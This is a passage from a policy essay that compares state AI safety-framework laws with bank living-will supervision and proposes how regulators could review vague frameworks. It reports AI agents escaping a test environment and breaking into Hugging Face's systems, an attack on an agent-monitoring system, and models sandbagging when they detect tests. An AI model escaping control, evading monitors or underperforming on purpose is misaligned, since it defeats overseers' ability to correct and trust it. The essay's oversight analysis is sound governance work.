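The scores measure vagueness imperfectly, because a framework also loses points for leaving out a topic. For example, the median company scored zero on having an executive dedicated to risk. Companies earn points mostly for making a commitment, whether or not it is a good one, so a developer could score well with precise thresholds that are far too high. Scoring also takes judgment. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta a slightly higher score than Google DeepMind, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent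 and Meta 5 percent, partly because it covered more than the frameworks. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

Some of the documents have since changed. Anthropic, for example, replaced its policy in February 2026. But the study is still good evidence of what developers chose to write before any state required a framework.

### What the three states require

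The three laws cover nearly the same companies and the same topics. They apply mainly to "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each framework must cover ten topics:

- how the developer uses national and international standards and industry best practice
- its capability thresholds, and how it assesses whether a model has reached them
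- the safeguards it applies as a result
- how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- its use of outside evaluators
- when and how it updates the framework
- how it protects unreleased models from theft
- how it identifies and responds to serious safety incidents
- the internal governance that makes sure all this happens
- the risks from using its own models internally, including a model getting around the company's oversight

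The list is reasonable and covers much of what the SaferAI researchers looked for. But the state laws only list subjects and, unlike Section 165(d), do not include a test of whether the company's answers are credible.

### California: publish it and follow it

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required a developer to write a framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it (full act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); framework section also in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten topics, but the developer does not have to show that its approach would keep the risk low.

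Nobody in the state government has a duty to read the framework. Developers send reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the Office of Emergency Services, which handles disasters. The office must review the incident reports, but the act does not give it a role in reviewing frameworks or a general power to make rules about them.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore weaken a threshold without anyone's permission, but outsiders can see the change and read the developer's reasons.

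The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The act lists four grounds: failing to publish or send a "compliant document", making a materially false or misleading statement about risk or compliance, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the developer's own framework. The penalty section does not provide for a notice of faults or a deadline for fixing them.

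### New York: "in detail", and an office that can write rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, but the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of the remaining provisions "a marked departure" from California's law.

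The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of the ten topics. In the Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the bill's sponsors cited this requirement as an improvement on California's law. The act doesn't define "in detail", so a developer could still argue that two general paragraphs are enough.

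The act also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can settle some of that argument because it may make rules to implement the act "as needed". It may also consider requiring developers to report and publish more, including by sending it their frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority broad and suggests that the department may want to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity.

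If the office made a rule that describing a threshold "in detail" means naming the test, the score that counts as dangerous and the action that follows, a framework missing any of these would probably no longer be a "compliant document", and the attorney general could sue. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to a power over vague frameworks. A developer might object that such a prescriptive rule goes beyond implementing a transparency law. The rule would be easier to defend if it required developers to disclose their thresholds but let them choose the levels.

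Even with such a rule, the act does not expressly let the office reject a framework or order a revision. The office would have to persuade the attorney general to sue. Penalties apply on much the same four grounds as in California, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The office has more direct control over registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the act does not mention refusing one because of a weak framework. The office can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

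The office is also very new. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported its first full-time appointment in September. The office opened registration on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That unit was still hiring. By comparison, the FDIC's resolution planning branch had dozens of staff in early 2023, despite its vacancies.

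Spangler reports that Governor Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The amended act doesn't mention one, so the state would probably need a new law, or at least a very broad reading of the office's power to make rules.

### Illinois: an audit of compliance

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. But the annual audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers only the developer's "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks and related disclosures.

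The act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start in January 2028. The auditor must then report on these matters, among others:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the section
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving how the developer ensures compliance
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough power

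The section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether it did. This is valuable because outsiders usually can't tell. They could notice, for instance, that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although xAI had promised in its framework to share such results. They would find it much harder to check a promise about internal security.

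The act does not require the auditor to test a model, or to decide whether a threshold is low enough or a safeguard strong enough. A vague framework also makes the audit less useful. If a developer promises "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor can confirm that it applied some and that managers considered them appropriate. A bold auditor might conclude that such text does not describe the developer's approach at all, and so does not meet the section's requirements. But the act uses the same wording as California's, which lacks New York's "in detail", and the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

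The act offers some protection against an auditor who favors the developer. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Illinois is stricter on this point than the bank regulators were in 2026, when they accepted reports from Citigroup's own audit department. The auditor must also get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.

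State officials receive the audit report with redactions for trade secrets, security and similar reasons, and the act does not expressly entitle them to the full version. The Federal Reserve and FDIC, by contrast, read the confidential part of every bank's plan.

A bad audit does not itself lead to a penalty. The attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't get an audit, and can seek penalties on the same grounds as in New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An audit report might supply evidence for such a case. But the act doesn't require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations, and it doesn't give the state's emergency management agency, which administers the law, general power to write rules about frameworks.

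### The powers side by side

The EU goes further than the three states. Developers that sign the code of practice under its AI Act must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The Act also lets the European Commission request corrective measures and impose fines.

| Law | Test for the document | Reviewer | Feedback to the company | Deadline for repair | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
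| Section 165(d), for banks | Credible, and would facilitate an orderly resolution | Federal Reserve and FDIC | Written notice of deficiencies after a joint rejection | Normally 90 days | Stricter financial requirements or limits on business; later, forced sales |
| California SB 53 | Describes the approach to ten topics | None assigned | None required | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Describes the handling of ten topics "in detail" | None assigned; oversight office may make rules | None required | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
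| Illinois SB 315 | Describes the approach to ten topics | Outside auditor, for compliance only | Audit report with recommendations | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Meets the code's risk management criteria | AI Office | Commission may request changes | No fixed period | Fines; Commission may also restrict a model |

The lack of a deadline for fixing faults may matter as much as the lack of a test. Regulators told Wells Fargo to fix specific faults in its plan by a set date, and limited its expansion when it didn't. In the three states, the attorney general's main tool is to sue over something that has already gone wrong. A developer that lost such a case would probably rewrite its framework, but the court might not tell it what the new version should contain.

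The fines are also small for these companies. For a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is:

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2 percent of annual revenue

Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit also brings bad publicity. But a large developer might find it cheaper to pay a fine than to delay a major release.

### No framework, a broken framework and a vague one

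The state laws deal very differently with a developer that publishes no framework, one that breaks its framework, and one whose framework is too vague to work.

Failure to publish a framework is the easiest violation to prove, because anyone can check the company's website. All three laws penalize it, although Illinois does so only from 2028. The same penalty should apply if a framework leaves out one of the ten topics, because it would not be a "compliant document".

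A developer that breaks its own framework also violates the law in all three states, but someone has to show what the developer promised and what it did. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under California's law.

Unfortunately, this penalty makes specific promises riskier than vague ones. Suppose one developer makes the invented promise above, with its thresholds of 30 percent for break-ins and 99 percent for blocked requests. A rival promises only "appropriate safeguards against cyber risks". Each releases a model that breaks into 45 percent of the networks, with safeguards that block 90 percent of requests. The first developer has broken its framework and could face a fine. The rival has probably kept its promise, although its model is just as dangerous.

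A developer can also reduce its legal exposure by writing two documents. In December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside its existing policy. The SaferAI researchers considered the existing policy more comprehensive. A developer can have good reasons to keep a legal document separate from an ambitious internal policy. But if the shorter document counts as the legal framework, the penalty for breaking a framework may not cover promises that appear only in the longer one.

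A framework that is too vague to work is the hardest to reach. An attorney general could try three arguments:

- The framework is so general that it does not "describe" the developer's approach, and so is not a compliant document. This is possible in California and Illinois but uncertain, because even a weak description is a description. It is stronger in New York, because of the words "in detail", and would be stronger still with a rule defining them.
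- The framework is misleading, because it implies safeguards that don't exist. All three laws forbid materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But they excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a vague promise is often too empty to be false.
- The developer did not follow its framework. This is the weakest argument, for the reason the example shows.

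New York may be able to use its law against vague frameworks if the office writes suitable rules and a court accepts them. California and Illinois can probably use theirs only in extreme cases. Under Section 165(d), by contrast, the agencies can reject a bank's plan directly because its triggers or criteria are too loose, as they did in 2016.

Section 165(d) also lets the agencies reject a plan that is specific but inadequate. State Street's plan relied on a specific level of capital, and the agencies rejected it partly because they thought that level was too low. None of the three state laws includes an equivalent power. A developer could apparently comply by publishing and following a clear framework with thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them.

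State legislators had a reasonable case for not giving officials the power to reject frameworks. Officials who reject a document need some idea of what a good one looks like, and the SaferAI scores suggest that even the best developers have not worked out how to set limits on risk. Publication at least lets outsiders compare frameworks and embarrass the worst companies. But the case is weaker against rejecting frameworks for vagueness than against rejecting them for setting the wrong threshold, because an official can see that a framework has no threshold without knowing what the right one is.

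### Stronger powers proposed in New York

Two New York legislators introduced a follow-up bill, the RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October 2026. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), independent, state-licensed examiners would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. The oversight office could limit the computing power a developer uses for training or automated AI research, if necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's release in New York.

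The bill would also cover any frontier developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, even if it has no product yet. That would close a gap in the current laws, whose coverage depends on revenue.

Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the examiners were among the bill's most important provisions. He cited an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents escaped from an internal test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside researchers who investigated had only a few days and limited access to company information. A licensed examiner with a legal right to information would be better placed, though how much better would depend on the details of that right.

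The proposed powers target dangerous activity more than badly written documents. An examiner could point out that a framework was too vague, and the office could impose much stronger sanctions than a fine. But cutting a developer's computing power would be a drastic response to a framework that lacks a threshold. Bank regulators could take the intermediate step of ordering a specific repair before resorting to tougher penalties.

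### What Congress might do

Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. In 2026, the White House considered requiring the government to review the most capable models, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. The June executive order set up only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models, according to CSIS. Five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to let a federal testing center evaluate their models before release.

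These arrangements let officials examine a model but don't give them the power to reject the developer's framework. The government can still restrict a model in other ways. In June it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing two of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft in October 2026. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That is a much higher bar than Section 165(d) sets. A vague framework could be a sign of danger, but it would rarely prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Outside evaluators would not need a license, unlike the examiners in New York's new bill. Safety advocates called the draft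 weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The Trump administration wants to go further and replace state rules with a light national standard. In December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct such a standard, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the laws in California and New York could be among the targets. California's law already does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrides the state laws without creating a federal power to review frameworks, developers could face even less pressure to write specific ones.

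## Reviewing an AI safety framework as the bank regulators reviewed a plan

Suppose an AI regulator could send developers the kind of letter that JPMorgan received in April 2016. It could reject any safety framework that is not credible or would not keep severe risks low, a test modeled on the one for banks. Now take a hypothetical developer, Larkfield, whose framework says, "If a model becomes highly capable at hacking, we will apply appropriate safeguards."

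Real frameworks contain similar wording. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three leading developers' promises about outside testing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind will use it "as appropriate", and OpenAI will use it "when available and feasible". These promises concern tests rather than safeguards, but they leave the developer just as free to decide later what it meant.

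### The letter

Larkfield's best model breaks into 25 percent of a set of test networks, and the score has been rising by about 3 percentage points a month. Larkfield's own risk analysis puts the point of serious danger at 50 percent. The company needs five months to build safeguards and have outsiders test them. The agency might write:

| Part of the letter | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | The clause does not define "highly capable", name a safeguard or set a date. This is a deficiency. |
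| Why it matters | Larkfield relies on safeguards to make its models safe to use. If nobody knows when work on them must start, they may not be ready in time. |
| Threshold | Give the score at which work on safeguards starts, and the score above which nobody may use a model without them. Justify both. |
| Action | Name the safeguards. Keep a model that passes the second score out of public and internal use until they work. |
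| Responsible person | Name an executive who can stop a release without the chief executive's consent. |
| Evidence | Supply results from outsiders who tried to defeat the safeguards, and from a drill in which the executive stopped a model. |
| Deadline | 90 days. |
| Consequence | If the repair fails, Larkfield may not release or widely use any model that is better at hacking than its current one. |

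As with JPMorgan's triggers, the agency leaves the company to choose the levels, but they have to follow from its own forecasts. The sum resembles the one for a bank's liquidity trigger:

warning score = dangerous score − (monthly rise × months needed to prepare)

For Larkfield, that is 50 − (3 × 5) = 35 percent. If it starts work at 40 percent, its model will probably become dangerous before the safeguards are ready.

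The letter meets the standard that *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes for any developer's public account of who controls its systems. The standard requires a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power, already used or tested, to stop the system. The paper argues that if nobody has tested the power, the developer has only claimed to have it, which is the reason for the drill.

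The same sentence could deserve a milder label at a company whose best model scored 2 percent and was barely improving. Little would depend on the sentence yet, and the agency could reasonably call it a shortcoming to fix by the next review. The bank regulators similarly treated loose triggers more leniently at banks that relied on them less.

### A specific clause that still fails

Larkfield sends back this revision: "If a model breaks into more than 90 percent of our test networks, then within 30 days our chief security officer, Dana Ruiz, will switch on a filter that blocks 95 percent of the harmful requests on our list."

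The new clause has a number, an action, a name and a deadline, and anyone with the test results could tell whether Larkfield had kept its promise. It is still a bad clause:

- The threshold is far above the 50 percent that Larkfield itself considers dangerous.
- People could use the model for up to 30 days without the filter.
- Larkfield runs the test on the finished product, which refuses some hacking tasks. The score therefore shows what the model is willing to do and may understate what it can do once someone gets around the refusals.
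- The filter is weak against anyone who keeps trying.

The last fault is easy to miss, because 95 percent sounds high. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, then:

chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent

The agency would have to reject the clause again, this time because it would be inadequate. State Street's capital level in 2016 had the same kind of fault.

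*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), separates two kinds of review. ARI is an advocacy group that wants a federal law on the most capable AI models. A "compliance" review would check whether a developer follows its framework, and an "adequacy" review would check whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. Private firms might eventually help with compliance reviews, but the government would always judge adequacy itself.

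### What the banking method would add

Congress gave the bank regulators a one-sentence test, and they eventually used it to tell JPMorgan which tables to fill in. An AI regulator could work the same way. It would not need to know in advance what every good framework contains, only to recognize that Larkfield's clause could not serve its purpose and explain why.

Reviewing a framework is probably easier than writing detailed rules. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues assume in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at specifying them, because the developers have more expertise and information. They recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight, building up the regulator's abilities, and moving toward specific rules over time. The bank regulators did roughly this when they turned demands on individual banks into guidance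 for all eight, though they later dropped some of those demands.

Comparing several frameworks would also help. If one developer gives a test score and another promises "appropriate safeguards", the second can't easily argue that a number is impossible. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a registry that would make such comparisons routine. A public authority would set scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan in a standard format, with thresholds, actions and resources. The registry would look for gaps and suggest improvements. Mengesha also explains that companies prefer to stay vague because it gives managers more freedom and strengthens their position with regulators and competitors.

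Comparing frameworks does not help, however, if they are all vague. A reviewer who saw only the three promises about outside testing might conclude that "as appropriate" was normal. In that case, the reviewer has to take the standard from the legal test.

The third advantage is that a regulator can escalate. It can let a company wait until its next framework to fix a small fault, then treat the fault as a deficiency if the company ignores it. Wells Fargo's case suggests that escalation can work, because the bank fixed its plan within months of regulators restricting its expansion. But the regulator has to be willing to escalate, and the agencies have left one of Citigroup's shortcomings open through two more plans.

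Research on ordinary bank supervision gives some indirect support. *Supervision Matters* (2026), a conference summary from Columbia SIPA, reports findings that examiners, especially on site, learn things public data do not show, and that enforcement actions restrain banks' risk-taking. It also reports that earlier intervention tightens credit. The equivalent drawback for AI might be slower access to useful models.

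### Proposals to supervise AI developers like banks

The most developed proposals borrow from everyday bank supervision. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as wide access to information combined with discretion about how to act on it. A company would have to accept supervision before doing certain things, such as training a very large model. Supervisors could start with informal advice and go as far as delaying a release or revoking a license.

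Some developers have already let outsiders examine their systems. In March 2026 an employee of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues, who describe both visits, want such assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

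Rosenbacke and colleagues think this leaves out what makes bank supervision effective. A bank can't choose whether to pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. They propose paying the outsiders from a pooled fund and letting them stop a short, published list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. A contract could give the outsiders this power before any law did. In the nineteenth century, American banks similarly let the New York clearing house, an association they belonged to, examine them and suspend those that failed.

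ARI would give the job to federal examiners from the start, in teams modeled on those the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest banks. It illustrates this with an invented company, Unicorn AI, in its first year under such a law. Government testers find that a new model has crossed the company's own hacking threshold. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and the company has seven days to respond with a plan. Meanwhile, it stops using the model internally, as its framework requires. The dispute takes a few weeks and stays confidential. The regulator later requires every developer to use better hacking tests.

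This is close to the Larkfield letter. The main difference is that Unicorn has already written a usable threshold that the examiners can hold it to, while they would first have to make Larkfield write one.

#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power and offshore oil rigs already require them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer would have to justify its framework as well as show that it had followed it. If a model scored 49 percent, Larkfield would have to argue that the model is safe without extra safeguards, rather than just report that the score was below 50.

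A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, much as a living will puts it on the bank. But a well-organized argument can look stronger than it is. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge criticism that safety cases give false assurance, and note that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work.

#### Buffers

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from bank capital rules, under which riskier assets require more capital. The proposal scores the damage a model could do if it went wrong:

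compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach range from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems. If two models differ only in reach, with one at 0.1 and the other at 0.4, the second scores four times as high. Its developer would need larger "buffers", such as more independent testing, tighter limits on the tools the model can use, or a slower rollout.

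Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for testers who are more independent and have better access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by a fully independent tester who can only send the model questions count as 200, while 250 hours by an equally independent tester with full access count as 250. The weighting would stop a developer from presenting a lot of shallow testing as thorough.

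Mehta also wants a public body to watch for dangers that build up across the industry, for example if the same trick defeats several developers' safeguards. Reviews of one company at a time can miss these dangers. Zhang similarly criticizes living wills, which lawmakers designed for the failure of one institution and officials hardly used in the panic of March 2023.

#### How far these proposals use living wills

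Mehta's paper discusses living wills and treats their AI counterpart as a plan for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. Preparing such a plan would force a developer to find out what depends on the model before having to switch it off in a hurry.

None of ARI's blueprint, its Unicorn story, Wills's essay or Mengesha's paper mentions living wills. Charnock and colleagues cite on-site bank examination as one precedent among several. The Larkfield letter and the argument that the 2016 rejections are a useful model for safety frameworks are therefore inferences from the banking record, not an established proposal.

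Mehta's comparison also points to a gap in the Larkfield letter. A living will assumes that the bank has failed, while most safety frameworks, as Mengesha points out, concentrate on preventing failure. An agency that followed the bank regulators' approach would also ask Larkfield how it would shut down a model already in wide use, who would lose an essential service, and how long the shutdown would take.

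### Speed

AI may change faster than any regulator can review it. The bank regulators allow themselves 12 months to respond to a plan. If an AI regulator took as long and Larkfield's score rose by 3 points a month, the score would go from 25 to 61 percent, well past the dangerous level, before Larkfield received its first response.

Even people inside a company can be slow to understand what they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but recognized its wider significance only after an audit in July. They suggest that developers publish how long each new system took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it, so that outsiders can see whether checking is falling behind.

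The best reply is that a framework can change more slowly than the models it covers. Once Larkfield has a sound threshold, it can apply that threshold to every new model without waiting for another letter. This approach fits the more general argument Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models.

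A developer can also state when its evidence expires. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a safety case allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and software around the model, and for a set amount of extra training. Once the developer uses up either allowance, it needs a new case. Larkfield could tie expiry to its rate of progress. If its score began rising by 6 points a month, the warning score would fall to 50 − (6 × 5) = 20 percent, which its current model has already passed.

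That answers the objection for dangers the framework already covers, but it doesn't help much with new kinds of danger. ARI would deal with those through emergency orders, which would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

### Measurement

Nobody can measure a dangerous ability as reliably as a bank can count its cash. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the field has no agreed way to measure a model's safety. Mehta adds that AI capability has no accounting identity for an auditor to check. JPMorgan's derivatives had to add up to the total it started with, but a list of a model's abilities can omit one without a visible gap. A model may also recognize a test and deliberately do badly.

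Even a simple score has a margin of error. If Larkfield used 40 test networks and its model broke into 10, the score is 25 percent. That result is consistent with a true success rate of about 14 to 40 percent on networks of the same kind, so the model may already have passed the warning score of 35. With 400 networks, the margin would shrink to about 4 points either way. Adding networks would not correct the score if the test networks were all easier or harder to break into than real ones.

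But the important figures in a living will are also uncertain, because they are forecasts of how much cash would leave the bank in a crisis that hasn't happened. Citigroup's turned out to be badly wrong. To deal with this uncertainty, the agencies required cautious assumptions and tested the bank's models. An agency reviewing AI frameworks could require a larger set of networks, a version of the model without its usual refusals, and a threshold low enough to allow for error.

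This reply is convincing for hacking, where testers can watch a model break into something. It is much weaker for the risk that a model deceives its developer or escapes its control, and it is also weak for very rare disasters. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case treats a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of causing 1,000 deaths as unacceptable, and no test could measure a risk that small directly. For those risks, an agency may have to settle for demanding better evidence and openly admitting that the evidence is incomplete.

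### Staff and access

According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest banks in 2014. That is 120 to 160 people, not counting the FDIC's reviewers. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models that developers submit voluntarily, has a budget of $15 million. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* says this is too small. New York's oversight office made its first full-time appointment only in September. Wills says AI companies can pay much more than a government, which makes it hard for supervisors to recruit experts and easier for companies to win the supervisors' sympathy.

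Staff without access can't do much either. The investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The LessWrong essay counts only three to six American companies at the frontier, where the worst risks are. If each were supervised by a Unicorn-style team of 10 to 12 people, six companies would require 60 to 72 people, plus the specialists who test models. In finance, supervised firms usually pay for their supervision through fees, and the largest AI developers could easily afford to do the same.

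A new agency could also start with the easiest work, checking frameworks for missing thresholds, names and deadlines, while it hired experts for the rest. One careful reader can see, without secret information, that Larkfield's first clause has no threshold. Judging the second clause requires the risk analysis and the test results, so the law would have to give the agency a right to them.

### Passing on paper

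Companies may learn to write what reviewers like. Larkfield could adjust its filter to block 95 percent of the requests on its own list without making the filter better at stopping others. Mengesha worries that companies will file detailed plans they have no capacity or intention to carry out. American Banker's *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness not paperwork* argues that making banks' plans ever longer brings less and less benefit and distracts regulators from preparing for a real failure.

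Banks have also gamed numerical rules. Mehta describes how they chose assumptions that made their assets look less risky, which reduced the capital they needed. International standards now limit this by requiring a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard method. Mehta similarly proposes that developers publish their own score for a model alongside one from a standard method, so that outsiders could see any large difference.

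The stronger remedy is to test the company without giving it the questions in advance, as the agencies did with Citigroup's derivatives. An AI agency could attack Larkfield's filter with requests that aren't on the list, or ask Dana Ruiz without warning to take a model out of use. Examiners who know a company well might also notice shortcuts. In ARI's story, they would ask why an evaluation that used to take six weeks now takes two.

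AI regulators have an advantage over bank regulators because they can have safeguards tested directly. Testers can attack a copy of a model, with its actual safeguards, before anyone else uses it, whereas nobody can put JPMorgan into bankruptcy to test its plan. The results are not conclusive, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, but they are better evidence than a bank can offer about how its own bankruptcy would go.

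### New leaders, new standards

A regulator's standards can change with its leadership. In 2025, the FDIC stopped applying the credibility test in its separate rule for insured banks. Mehta gives another example. In 2023, officials tightened the process for deciding which financial companies need special supervision, then proposed in 2026 to reverse part of the change.

Discretion can also make a regulator harsher. ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". A developer blocked this way has the same problem as the bank that told GAO it didn't know what the agencies wanted. Mehta warns that officials could use safety powers to punish companies that have fallen out of political favor.

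Writing the test into law helps because officials can't waive it. The FDIC's insured-bank plans lack that protection because, according to an OCC speech, no statute explicitly requires or authorizes them. Courts could also review the harshest orders, and published letters would make a sudden change of standard easier to see.

ARI would go further and forbid the regulator from ever lowering the margin of safety, even when relaxing a technical requirement. ARI is concerned about companies as well as officials, and its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Mehta prefers requirements that relax when AI progress slows, partly because politicians are more likely to keep rules that can loosen.

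ARI's approach is safer if the early standards are sensible, and Mehta's is safer if they are badly designed. Nobody yet knows how to set good limits for AI, so it seems best to compromise by making the duty to have a threshold permanent but allowing its level to be revised if the reasons are published.

No law can make officials use their powers, though. In 2026 the agencies doubted that American Express's plan was feasible, but did not call the problem a deficiency or even a shortcoming. The reply to this objection is the weakest of the five.

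### Design choices

#### One reviewer or two

Two agencies are harder for an industry to win over than one, and Wills lists overlapping supervisors among the remedies for industry influence over regulators. But under the banking rules, a plan passes whenever the agencies disagree, which protected eleven banks in 2014 and Citigroup in 2024. A single agency should therefore decide whether an AI safety framework passes, and a separate body should check its work and publish any disagreement. If lawmakers insist on two agencies, they could let a framework pass only when both accept it. One agency could then block a good framework, so the company would need a quick appeal.

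#### Public or confidential letters

Companies are more candid with supervisors who keep their secrets, and a published letter about a weak safeguard could help an attacker. In the ordinary case, ARI keeps Unicorn's whole dispute private. But if the letters stay private, other developers can't learn from them and the public can't tell whether the agency is being too lenient with a company.

The redacted bank letters of 2016 are a good model for publishing reviews of AI safety frameworks. The agency could publish each finding, the reason for it, the required fix and the deadline, but leave out how testers got past a filter. Charnock and colleagues make a useful suggestion for evaluators' reports, which is that the developer may remove sensitive information but not unfavorable findings, and that the evaluator should say whether the removals affect the conclusions.

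#### By calendar or before a release

An agency needs to review a framework regularly, because a company can become riskier without releasing anything. It also needs a check tied to new models, because a dangerous one could appear the day after an annual review. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that developers already work with CAISI on tests before release. Third Way would make pre-release reviews compulsory and ban the release of any model that fails.

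A check before public release can come too late, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were still in internal testing. In ARI's story, the company gives 45 days' notice before it uses a new model internally. Government testers then have 30 days to test it, with extensions only for good reason. If they find nothing, the company may go ahead, so the government can't delay it indefinitely. But if the agency is understaffed, a model could pass because nobody had time to test it properly, so the agency should have to state what it tested.

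The depth of review can vary too. For banks, the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) distinguishes automated monitoring, continuous monitoring of a firm's reports, and full examinations for the biggest risks. An AI regulator could track test scores automatically and save full examinations for models close to a threshold.

#### Limits on growth or on deployment

The agencies stopped Wells Fargo from expanding in certain ways but let it keep serving its customers. The closest AI equivalent is a cap on the computing power a developer may use for training. A cap slows the development of more dangerous models but does nothing about one that already exists. A ban on deploying that model addresses it directly, and the developer loses money every week that a rival's product is on sale.

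For Larkfield, a narrow ban on deployment makes more sense. Its clause doesn't make clear when safeguards must be ready for a stronger hacking model, so the company should not release such a model, or use it widely internally, until it has fixed the clause. Its existing products could stay on sale. Similarly, ARI would halt further development or deployment until a dispute over safeguards is settled.

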